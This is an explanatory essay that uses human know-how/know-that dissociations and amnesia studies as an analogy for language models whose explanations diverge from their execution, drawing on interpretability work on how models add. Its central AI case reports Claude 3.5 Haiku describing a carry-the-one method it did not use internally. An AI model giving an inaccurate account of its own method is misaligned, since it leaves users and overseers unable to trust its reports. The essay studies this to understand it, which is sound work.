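# Human declarative and procedural dissociations as an analogy for the gap between explaining and executing in AI

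## What does it mean to explain a procedure and to execute it?

Most people who can ride a bicycle cannot explain how they stay upright on it. Psychologists describe this as a gap between two kinds of knowledge. Declarative knowledge is knowledge of facts and events that a person can recall and usually put into words, such as the date of a wedding or the rule for carrying in addition. Procedural knowledge is knowledge that a person shows by performing a task, whether or not they can describe it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have gaps that look similar. A model can output a correct description of a procedure and then execute it incorrectly, or it can output the right answer with an account of a method it did not use. The human findings are much older and may help explain the findings on machines.

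A cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, as Polanyi (1962) pointed out in *Tacit Knowing*, or he may have an entirely wrong idea, and he can ride perfectly well either way. He might say, for instance, that the spinning wheels act as gyroscopes and that he would fall over without them. *The stability of the bicycle*, published in Physics Today, describes an experimenter's attempt to build an unridable bicycle. He mounted a second wheel on the front fork, clear of the ground, which he could spin against the real front wheel to oppose its gyroscopic effect. The bicycle felt a bit strange, but he rode it easily with the extra wheel spinning in either direction or standing still, so riders evidently do not need the gyroscopic effect to stay upright.

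Polanyi called what the rider has tacit knowledge, which guides performance but which its holder cannot fully state. On his account, the rider relies on many small muscular acts while attending to the ride as a whole, and so knows the acts only by what they achieve together. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, but his point was that the performer knew how to make them before anyone studied them.

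### Knowing how and knowing that

*The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) gave philosophers their standard version of the distinction between knowing that something is the case and knowing how to do something. Ryle attacked what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a rule and then applies it. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it. Ryle objected that people often act intelligently without having formulated a rule. For example, a witty man can make good jokes and spot bad ones but cannot give a recipe for them. His main argument is a regress. A person can be sensible or stupid in choosing a relevant rule and in applying it to the case at hand. If doing anything sensibly required first considering a rule, then considering that rule sensibly would require first considering another, and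 nobody could ever get started. He added that a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by endorsing Clausewitz's strategic principles. Ryle concluded that knowing how is an ability, and that knowing truths, however many, is no substitute for it.

Most philosophers accepted this for half a century, until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in "Knowing How" (2001) that knowing how is itself knowledge of facts. They argue partly from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows a fact that answers a question. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same construction, so it should also mean that she knows a fact, namely, of some way of playing, that it is a way she could play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, they reply to the regress argument that only intentional actions draw on know-how, such as a clown's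 deliberate tumble but not a clumsy man's trip. A person can act on a fact without intentionally calling it to mind, as a driver does when braking at a red light. If considering the fact is not an intentional act, it needs no know-how of its own, and the regress stops.

The obvious objection to this view is that a person can, it seems, learn the relevant fact without learning the skill. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner now knows this fact but still can't swim. Intellectualists usually reply that the swimmer knows the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, that she represents the way of swimming in a form she can act on. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this does not solve the problem, and Noë (2005) denies in *Against intellectualism*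 that Stanley and Williamson gave any reason to take their proposal seriously.

This dispute matters less here than one might expect, because even intellectualists do not claim that a skilled person can always say what she knows. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) holds that whether someone can verbalize a piece of knowledge is irrelevant to whether she has it. Stanley and Krakauer also warn against equating procedural knowledge with skill. Skill at tennis includes choosing the right shot, which they think rests on facts, and moving precisely, which they grant may not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some intellectualists also argue against their critics that knowing how to perform a task differs from knowing how to explain how one performs it. Explaining is a separate task that takes its own skill, and a person can be good at either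 task and bad at the other.

### Four patterns

People use "gap between saying and doing" to describe several different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

- Skill without memory of the training. The person improves with practice but cannot recall having practised, as happened with H.M., a patient who could form no new memories of facts or events after brain surgery and still got better at tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror.
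- Skill without a statable rule. People recognize a familiar face at a glance, but, as Polanyi observed, any description they can give of it would usually fit millions of other people.
- Misreported method. The person does the task correctly and gives a wrong account of how. Ball players shift their gaze ahead of the ball one or more times during its flight, yet believe that they track it the whole way, according to an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a machine case.
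- Failed execution. The person describes the procedure correctly and does not carry it out correctly. A medical student may have learned the symptoms of a disease from the textbook and still miss it at the bedside.

In the first two patterns, there is something the person cannot say, whereas in a misreport the person says something false. H.M. could not recall his training sessions, but that alone does not show that he would have described his method wrongly. Failed execution also covers two situations. The medical student has never acquired the skill. Ryle also mentions people who plan shrewdly but perform stupidly, flouting their own precepts, and some of them may be able to perform well on another day. A single failure does not show which situation has occurred, so a fair test has to give the same person or model many attempts under different conditions.

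### What a dissociation can prove

A dissociation is a finding that one ability is impaired or absent while another is intact. One such finding does not establish that the two abilities depend on separate systems, because damage to a single system can produce the same pattern. Suppose one memory system supports two tasks, and the harder task needs the system at 60% of its normal strength while the easier one needs 20%. An injury that reduces the system to 40% will leave a person unable to do the harder task but still able to do the easier one.

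Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one ability is more impaired than the other in some patients or conditions and the reverse is true in others. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the textbook example that patients with damage to Broca's area of the brain have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area have trouble understanding it. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both results, because if production were simply the harder task, patients who have trouble understanding speech should have even more trouble producing it.

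*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* contains a short proof that a double dissociation refutes every theory in which the scores on two tasks depend only on the strength of a single process and never fall as that strength rises. Let the scores be *C* = *f*(*p*) and *D* = *g*(*p*), where *p* is the strength of the process. Suppose there is a double dissociation, so that *C* is lower in condition 1 than in condition 2, but *D* is higher. Then *p* must be lower in condition 1 to explain *C* and higher to explain *D*, which is impossible.

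That result rules out only theories in which a single quantity pushes both scores the same way, and a theory can have more than one quantity without having separate systems. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reports simulations with a model of memory that has no dedicated verbal or visual module, in which the tasks differ mainly in the features that people encode. With a few parameter changes, the model reproduced a double dissociation of the kind psychologists had taken as evidence for two separate stores. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes the same point about patients, whose double dissociations may come from changes in how the brain controls or recruits its networks, or from how it reorganizes after an injury. It also cites older work in which artificial neural networks produced double dissociations without having separable components in any strong sense. Language models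 are neural networks too, so the caution applies to them directly.

This does not rule out separate systems. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory* argues that verbal short-term memory, at least, has its own subsystem. It draws on a patient, JB, whose impairment was confined to verbal short-term memory and whose brain damage was correspondingly selective. It allows that other operations, such as those dealing with meaning, may be organised differently. The argument is stronger than one from test scores alone because the anatomical and behavioural evidence agree. I think a claim about separate systems needs at least this kind of second line of evidence.

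### What a language model is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the text available to it, including the user's question and whatever the model has already written. The model turns each token in the context into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic. This arithmetic uses fixed numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. One run through this process is called a forward pass. The model then picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs again, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred forward passes.

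Suppose a user asks a model for the sum of two numbers, gets the answer at once, and then asks how the model got there. The model did the arithmetic in the forward passes that produced the digits. Later passes produce the explanation, using the text so far and intermediate values the network has already computed. These passes may use traces of the calculation, but they could also produce a fluent account from what the model learned in training about how people add. If the model instead writes out its working before the answer, the written steps become part of the context it uses to produce the answer.

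Developers set a network's weights by training it. In the longest stage of training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The text includes sums with their answers and textbook explanations of how to add, but almost nothing about how this particular network adds. Training makes the network better at continuing both sums and explanations, but does not require it to use the same internal mechanisms for both.

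Two further kinds of training usually follow. In training on human preferences, people compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. A person comparing two explanations can judge whether they are clear and agree with the textbook, but cannot see whether either matches what happened inside the network. In the other kind, a program scores the model's results on checkable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests, and the weights shift towards outputs that score well. This rewards correct execution, but it rewards a true account of the method only to the extent that writing one helps to reach the result.

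### What a useful analogy would have to share

At a minimum, a person and a model can share a behaviour, as when both explain a sum by the method taught in school although they did it another way. Ryle's example of a clown shows how little this can mean. The clown trips and tumbles just as clumsy people do, but on purpose and after much rehearsal. Someone who judged only by the fall, and so studied clumsiness to understand clowns, would learn nothing about them.

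A shared cause would make the analogy much stronger. Suppose people misreport how they did a sum because the process that produces the explanation has no access to the process that did the sum, and fills in a plausible story from general knowledge. If the same is true of a language model, then the human case explains the machine case in a fairly strong sense, even though brains and weights have little else in common. Establishing this requires looking inside the model, or altering it and seeing whether its reports change.

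A middle position is that the human findings predict what models will do, though nobody knows whether the causes match. For example, if practice makes a skill harder for people to describe, researchers can test whether further training on a task makes a model's account of its own method less accurate. If the analogy kept passing such tests, it would be a useful guide to what to try next. Relying on it in untested conditions would still be risky, because without a shared cause there is no particular reason for the agreement to continue.

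## How do language models explain one method and use another?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's language models added 36 and 59, and asked the model how it had got its answer. The model correctly answered 95, but it described the method children learn at school, which differed from the one the researchers had found inside it.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

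In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which internal steps led to the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained a substitute network that roughly reproduces the model's internal activity using 30 million "features", few of which are active at any moment. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. The team then worked backwards from the model's answer to find which features had contributed to it, and drew the result as an attribution graph, a partial map of how features influenced one another and the output.

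For 36 + 59, the graph contains two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. Features for a number ending in 9 feed a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. The step from 6 and 9 to 5 works like one entry in a memorized addition table.

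The model needs both paths to get the answer. "Near 92" leaves several candidates, and "ends in 5" leaves 85, 95, 105 and so on, but the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be rough, since anything between 90 and 100 would give the same answer. On this account, the model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column, because the estimate is already based on both digits of each number.

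An attribution graph describes the substitute network, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. The researchers tested these by altering features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as the graph implied. For the addition features, they show a test on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, one of many texts that activate the feature for 6 plus 9 without mentioning addition. The journal began in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic, although the test used a different prompt from 36 + 59.

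### The explanation the model gave

When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a brief account of how it got 95, the model output that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). They also traced the answer 95 in this conversation, from the prompt that came before the explanation, and found the same set of features as in the bare sum they had traced first. This suggests that the model had not switched to the school method because the question was worded differently.

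The explanation is partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9 using a memorized fact. But it leaves out the estimate and includes a carry that the graph doesn't support.

The reason for this is less clear. The team traced how the model computed the answer but did not report tracing how it generated the explanation, so they showed that the explanation was wrong but not what produced it. The forward passes that generated the explanation may or may not have used information left over from the calculation, and researchers are trying to settle this with experiments on introspection. The wording of the request may also have mattered. People often ask "how did you get that?" when they want a justification, and the school method is a good justification of 95.

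Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but develops its own way of adding. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which summarizes the same research for general readers, says only that the mismatch "may reflect" this difference. That caution seems right to me, because studying a single model can't show what different training would have produced. One test would be to train a model on texts in which people explain sums by estimating the size of the answer and then working out the last digit. If Lindsey and colleagues are right, the model's explanations should change even if its way of adding does not.

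This evidence comes from one sum and one model, which is now two years old. The researchers call their examples existence proofs and say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and a person needs a few hours to understand the result. The case therefore shows that a model can misreport its method, but not how often this happens. A proper replication would trace many sums in a newer model and collect that same model's explanations of how it solved them.

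### Do other models add the same way?

Other researchers have looked inside other models to see how those models add numbers. Their work is evidence about whether the school method would be an accurate description, but it can't show whether the models misreport their methods.

A language model represents a number as a long list of values, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in three mid-sized models these points lie along a generalized helix, a shape something like a spiral staircase. A point's height on the helix can carry the number's rough size, and its angle can carry the number's place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. They propose that the models add by a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for the two numbers into the helix for their sum,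 a little like moving an hour hand six hours on from 8 to reach 2. They checked the proposal by intervening on the models' internal activity.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a related mechanism in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. Each number has a position on several circles, and each circle represents the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. For example, 17 is at 1 on the circle for 2, at 2 on the circle for 5 and at 7 on the circle for 10. To add 6 and 8, the model adds the remainders on every circle at the same time and gets 0, 4 and 4. Those results fit 4, 14 and 24, so the model also needs a way to determine the sum's approximate size. It could use its circle for 100, though Goodfire's researchers suspect that large circles are imprecise. If so, the method is similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which combines a rough size with an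 exact last digit.

The same mechanism handles dates. To find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the positions on the circles, the model's answer changed to a different month. However, they had enlarged the circles to many times their natural size, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

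*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) starts from the mistakes that models make in addition. A model writes a sum from left to right, so it has to produce the first digit before it has worked through the digits that decide whether there is a carry. The paper argues that models deal with this by looking only one digit ahead. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit must be 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so whether there is a carry into the hundreds depends on the ones digits. The correct answer is 402, but a model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

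Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Both models predicted the first digit well except when the tens digits added up to 9, which is where the rule fails. The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. While the model was producing the first digit, a probe could recover the last digit less than 24% of the time. Llama-3-8B writes three digits at once, but it had the same trouble with six-digit sums when the carry had to cross from one group of three to the next. The team did not test larger models.

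They also calculate that the rule should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral when the prompt contained no example. I think this calculation is slightly off because it treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. If the digits are random, 10 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 9. A guess on those pairs would be wrong half the time, so the rule should score about 95%. Gemma does a little better, which suggests that it makes some use of the last digit.

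Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an account in which all the later digits count. They studied Qwen3-4B adding three ten-digit numbers and propose that the model tracks a continuous quantity, the carry potential. If the columns to the right of the current digit add up to *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, the carry potential is

Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + …

and the correct carry is the whole-number part of Φ. For the first digit of 147 + 293, Φ = 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, which is safely above 1. For 147 + 255, Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. A little noise in the model's estimate could push this below 1, and the model would then miss the carry and write 3 instead of 4. This would explain why models so often miss a digit by exactly one.

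The two accounts therefore predict trouble with the same sums, but for different reasons, and comparing 250 + 140 with 255 + 144 could distinguish them. In both sums, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits produce no carry. If the model looks only one digit ahead, it should do equally badly on both. If it has a noisy estimate of Φ, it should do worse on the second, where Φ is 0.99 rather than 0.90.

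Some of the other disagreements may come from differences in model and task, since Claude 3.5 Haiku was adding two-digit numbers and Qwen3-4B was adding ten-digit ones. Some may also be differences in description, because a feature that turns 6 and 9 into 5 and a turn around a circle of remainders could be the same mechanism. None of these studies found a model working through the columns from right to left, as children learn to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation would therefore be wrong if one of these models gave it for a sum done without written working, but it might well be right for a model that wrote out the columns first.

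### Right description, wrong execution

In the 36 + 59 case, the answer was right and the explanation was wrong. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) describes the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4 said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. GPT-4o also said that 9.11 is greater. Yet both models could describe how to compare decimals by lining up the decimal points and comparing the digits from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4 even used the same two numbers as a worked example and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

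Difficulty alone doesn't explain the error, because comparing two decimals is easy and the model did it correctly in the worked example but incorrectly when asked directly. The gap between description and performance was real, but it depended on how the question came up. One possible reason is that the steps in the worked example came before the conclusion and could influence it, whereas the model may have produced an answer first when asked directly. Zhang offers the case as an illustration, and it doesn't tell us how often such failures happen.

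Zhang calls the pattern "computational split-brain syndrome", after a neurological condition, and gives a three-part argument that it comes from how language models are built and trained.

1. A model learns one representation of a token from every kind of text that contains it. When Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat, an older model, continue the phrase "9.11 is a", it produced words such as "day" and "tragedy". After "9.9 is a" it produced "number" and "decimal".
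2. The parts of the network that have to produce a new number compute functions made of straight-line pieces. Such functions cannot multiply exactly, so training fills them with memorized patterns instead.
3. Training a model to predict the next token teaches it to continue descriptions of a procedure and to continue examples of it, but gives it no means of using the first to guide the second.

Zhang concludes that reliable execution is impossible for these models without outside help or written working.

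The second part doesn't apply to Zhang's own example. To compare 9.9 with 9.11, a network only has to subtract one from the other and check the sign, and straight-line functions can subtract exactly. Even multiplication only has to be accurate enough for the right token to get the highest score. Zhang accepts that a network could in principle approximate multiplication over a limited range, but argues that training does not lead it there. That doesn't show that the architecture makes the task impossible. Zhang also holds that general models have no reusable circuitry for arithmetic, but Goodfire found that Llama 3.1 uses one addition mechanism for numbers, months and days of the week.

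For the third part, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three ways: as instructions, as an equation, and as a sentence that included the result. LLaMA2-7B-chat's internal representations of the instructions formed clusters well away from those of the other two forms. Zhang plotted the clusters with t-SNE, which flattens points from thousands of dimensions onto a page. t-SNE is designed to keep neighbouring points together, but the distances it shows between clusters can mislead, and Zhang admits that it may miss relevant structure. Zhang also measured the distances between the clusters' average positions in the original dimensions, and the instructions were still separate from the other two forms.

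This second measurement addresses the flattening, but not the more basic problem that the three kinds of text use different words. Any system that represents text would probably separate a sentence about how to multiply from a line such as "56 × 76 = 4256", whether or not it used the same mechanism for both. Llama 3.1 uses the same addition mechanism for questions about months and for bare sums, although these also look quite different. To show that instructions cannot guide execution, someone would have to alter the model's representation of the instructions and find that the calculation stayed the same.

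Zhang expected the problem to persist in reasoning models, which write long working before they answer, but left the test to later research.

### Following a procedure step by step

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models, many of them reasoning models, lists of arithmetic steps to carry out. Each list starts with two numbers and has between 5 and 95 steps. The first step might be to add the two numbers, and the next to subtract the second number from the result. On average, the models' first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step lists and 20% of the 95-step lists.

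The results on short procedures are evidence against a strict reading of Zhang's claim. Six of the models, including Kimi-K2.5 and OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model, lost more than 55 percentage points between the shortest procedures and the longest, so each must have solved more than 55% of the shortest. But they often wrote out their steps, which Zhang regards as a way to work around the limitation without removing it. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models.

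The researchers gave the model the procedure in the prompt and never asked it to explain the procedure, so they had no separate measure of knowledge to compare with performance. The fall from 63% to 20% therefore does not establish that a model knew the procedure and failed to follow it. Small errors also add up over a long calculation. If a model gets each step right 98.3% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer, it will finish a 95-step procedure correctly only about 20% of the time (0.983⁹⁵ ≈ 0.20). A person doing 95 steps of mental arithmetic would hardly do better, and nobody would take their mistakes as proof that they had not understood the instructions.

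Some of the tasks were also extremely demanding because repeated multiplication produced results larger than 10¹⁹⁰ and answers had to match the reference to three decimal places. On average, the models did about 35 percentage points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The share of responses with a readable answer also fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, so a good part of the decline may come from responses without one.

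Panda and colleagues do have evidence of errors besides bad arithmetic. As the procedures got longer, the models more often wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. Accuracy also fell by about 24 points when a step could depend on results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. The models seem to have lost track of where they were or what they had calculated, which is still a limit on carrying out long tasks. To find a gap between knowledge and action, researchers would need to stop a model at the step where it goes wrong and test whether it can correctly state what that step requires.

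### Scoring the strategy and the execution separately

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) measured whether a language model identified the right principle separately from whether it executed that principle correctly. The study used economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of competition, in which two sellers choose their locations and prices, and each customer buys wherever the price plus the cost of travel is lowest. In three of the questions, the language model had to infer something hidden, such as a rival's costs from its prices. Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged each response on both measures.

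Singh tested GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model. Each model answered three wordings of each of the three questions, three times per wording, for a total of 27 responses per condition. In one condition, the model had to first state the principles, then make predictions from them, and finally decide. The table gives response counts calculated from the published percentages.

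| Model and condition | Right principle | Right execution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, no help | 8 (29.6%) | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, no help | 10 (37.0%) | 5 (18.5%) | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini, three phases | 7 (25.9%) | 7 (25.9%) | 4 |

The last column suggests that GPT-5-mini still had a gap when it worked in phases, although Singh concludes from the two equal rates that this method "fully closes" it. The gap figures make sense if they count the responses that identified the right principle but failed to execute it. On that reading, four of the seven responses with the right principle still failed, and four others were executed correctly without it. The rates also became equal partly because fewer responses identified the right principle, seven compared with ten.

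GPT-4.1-mini's result could easily be due to difficulty. Naming a principle is probably easier than working out its consequences in numbers, so a model of modest ability might often manage the first and never the second. GPT-5-mini's result is harder to explain this way. With no help, it identified the right principle in ten responses but executed only two of them correctly. It also executed three others correctly without identifying the right principle, which should hardly ever happen if naming the principle were just the easier part of a single ability.

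Three responses are very few, and some may have been lucky. Their classification also depends on GPT-5.2's judgement. A human scorer agreed with GPT-5.2 on 176 of 180 responses, but Singh reports this agreement for overall marks out of ten, not for the separate judgements about principle and execution.

GPT-5-mini's average mark across the study's eight questions rose by 0.31 out of 10 when it was instructed to state principles first, while GPT-4.1-mini's fell by 0.40. These effects are small and may have come from the extra structure rather than the principles. Still, they give some reason to doubt Zhang's view that what a model states cannot guide what it does.

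## What can amnesic patients learn without remembering the training?

Psychologists were scoring knowledge and performance separately long before language models existed. Some of their clearest results come from people with amnesia, who can improve at a task from day to day without remembering ever practising it.

### H.M. and the star in the mirror

Henry Molaison, known as H.M., had epilepsy that drugs could not control. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of his brain. This region lies on the inner side of each temporal lobe and includes the hippocampus. The operation made his seizures much rarer, but afterward he forgot events soon after they happened. He did badly on memory tests with words, faces, tunes and mazes, whether he had to recall something or only recognize it.

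Most of his other abilities survived. He could follow complicated sentences and understand jokes that relied on a double meaning. According to AAAS's *The Nature of Amnesia*, his IQ was above average and he could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds. He could therefore understand what a researcher wanted and do it, though he soon forgot the conversation.

In work reported in 1962, the psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace a star. The Scientist's *Neuroscience's famed patient dies* explains that the star had a double outline and that he had to keep his pencil between the two lines while watching only a mirror. This is hard at first because a reflection reverses one direction of movement, so someone who drifts towards a line and corrects in the way that looks right will push the pencil further off course.

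According to an open textbook from Atlantic OER, he practiced the task for 30 trials over three days. He became faster and made fewer errors, within each day and from one day to the next. Yet he never remembered the earlier sessions, and the task did not feel familiar to him.

Milner reported no results from healthy people, so her data showed that H.M. learned but not whether he learned as well as a healthy person would. On later motor tasks he started out worse than healthy volunteers and moved slowly, probably because an epilepsy drug had damaged his cerebellum, but he improved steadily over several days. *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues, 1993) compared patients with amnesia and patients with Alzheimer's disease to a healthy group on mirror tracing. Both patient groups remembered little of the experience,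 but they learned to trace, and kept the skill over 24 hours, as well as the healthy group did. H.M. still had the skill a year later.

The patients also did as well as healthy people when Gabrieli and colleagues switched to a different pattern. The patients must have learned something general about how to move when the view is reversed, not just the hand movements for one shape.

In a maze experiment in the 1960s, H.M. had to find his way through a maze by touch, using a stylus. With practice he got through it faster but made as many wrong turns as before, so he had learned how to handle the stylus but not the route.

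### Other tasks and other patients

In rotor pursuit, a person tries to keep a stylus on a small metal target on a spinning turntable. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues, in *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia*, gave this task to 28 amnesic patients and 66 healthy people. Fifteen of the patients had damage to the medial temporal lobe, as H.M. did, and 13 had damage to the basal forebrain, which is further forward. All 28 learned the skill normally. The researchers also followed a patient, Boswell, who had one of the most severe impairments on record in learning facts and events. After two years, he had kept the skill as well as healthy people had.

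The spared learning extends beyond movement. In *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) review research on the syndrome, a form of amnesia caused by a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually in people with alcoholism. They describe a 1980 experiment by Neal Cohen and Larry Squire on reading mirror-reversed words. The participants were four Korsakoff patients, three people with amnesia from electroconvulsive therapy, one patient with another brain injury, and six healthy people. They read aloud the three reversed nouns on each card and pressed a button when finished. Everyone read five blocks of ten cards a day for three days, and one more block 13 weeks later.

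Half of the cards reappeared during the experiment, and the other half were new. A person can read new cards faster only by getting better at mirror reading in general, but remembering the words also helps with repeated cards. The patients became faster on both kinds, though repetition helped them less than it helped the healthy readers, and they had trouble recognizing the words afterwards. Yet after 13 weeks without practice, they had kept the skill as well as the healthy readers had.

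A later study in the same review, by Martone and colleagues, makes it unlikely that this result reflects a single weakened memory, with recognizing words just being harder than learning to read in a mirror. It compared eight Korsakoff patients with ten people who had Huntington's disease, which damages the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The Korsakoff patients learned to read mirrored words at a normal rate but did not recognize the words they had read, while the Huntington's patients recognized the words but did not learn the skill at a normal rate. This double dissociation is consistent with the anatomy, since the two groups had damage in different places. The groups were small, and Oudman and colleagues warn that many studies of Korsakoff patients also lacked healthy participants for comparison.

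In one study from the review, Charness and colleagues taught one Korsakoff patient and seven healthy people an algorithm for squaring two-digit numbers, in seven sessions on separate days. (One shortcut of this kind turns 43² into 40 × 46 + 9, which is 1849.) The patient applied the algorithm at the same rate as the others, but he could not state it when asked, and he could not handle exceptions to it. The researchers suggested that each step had come to trigger the next one directly.

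Practice does not help patients much on some tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a person moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Korsakoff patients improved less than healthy people on a version that takes at least 31 moves, although one patient learned a seven-move version at the normal rate. H.M. could not learn the puzzle either. The puzzle requires planning, which may be why repetition alone is not enough.

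Amnesic patients can also have trouble with unconscious learning. In the serial reaction time task, a person presses the key under whichever of four positions lights up, without being told that the positions follow a repeating sequence. Korsakoff patients speed up on this sequence as healthy people do, though their responses are slower overall. But *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning* cites studies in which patients with medial temporal damage were worse at unconsciously learning "second-order" regularities, where the next item depends on the two before it. So the hippocampus may be important for learning some complex relations, whether or not the learner is aware of them.

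### Predicting the weather

The weather prediction task was an attempt to study habits that involve no skilled movement. On each trial, a person sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, predicts rain or sunshine, and then sees the outcome. One card goes with rain 75% of the time, and another with sunshine 75% of the time. Each of the other two goes with its usual outcome only 57% of the time. Researchers count a prediction as correct if it matches the more likely outcome, even when the other outcome occurs.

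There are 14 possible combinations of cards, and the same combination can be followed by rain on one trial and sunshine on the next. The designers expected that this would make memorizing useless and that people would gradually learn the probabilities without being able to state them.

In 1996, Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire compared amnesic patients with people who had Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the striatum, part of the basal ganglia. The amnesic patients learned to predict the weather but remembered little about the training, whereas the Parkinson's patients remembered the training but did not learn the task. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, describe this as a double dissociation during early training. It resembles the dissociation in mirror reading, but here the visible response is only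 a choice between two answers.

The amnesic patients may not have learned normally from the start. Kalra (2025), in *Asking the right questions*, a review of ways to separate declarative and procedural learning, reports that amnesic patients lag behind in the first 50 trials and catch up later. This fits poorly with a double dissociation in early training. If Kalra is right, healthy people may use declarative memory at first, and the amnesic patients' learning was slower than normal rather than fully spared.

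Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues raise a different problem, that people can score well on the task in several ways. They tested 22 healthy young adults on a version in which four sea animals predicted sun or snow, two with 80% accuracy and two with 60%. Over 100 trials, 20 of the 22 beat chance. The researchers then looked at how those 20 responded to each combination of animals.

The most revealing combinations had both strong cues, which pointed to opposite outcomes, and one weak cue that should have decided the answer. People chose correctly only 54% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 69% when a weak cue appeared alone. If they had simply added up the evidence, the strong cues would have cancelled out and the weak cue would have counted as much as it did alone. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the strong cues and used the weak ones only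 when the strong ones did not conflict. They think this takes flexible learning that may depend on the hippocampus, and that the task therefore does not primarily measure non-declarative memory.

The gap between 54% and 69% may also be partly due to less consistent feedback. The feedback agreed with the correct answer on 7 of 9 trials for a weak cue alone, but on only 5 of 8 for the conflicting combinations. Another 15 people were tested with 200 trials and still had trouble with the conflicting combinations, but more trials would not help if the feedback remained just as inconsistent. Giving more weight to reliable cues also doesn't show that someone is doing it consciously, since people could do this out of habit.

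An earlier study by Mark Gluck and colleagues asked people which strategy they used, and their answers did not always match the strategy that best fitted their choices. This is weak evidence that people misreported their method, because several strategies predict nearly the same choices. When Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues applied Gluck's criterion to their own data, an average of 6.5 of the 12 strategies they modelled fitted each person's choices well enough to meet it.

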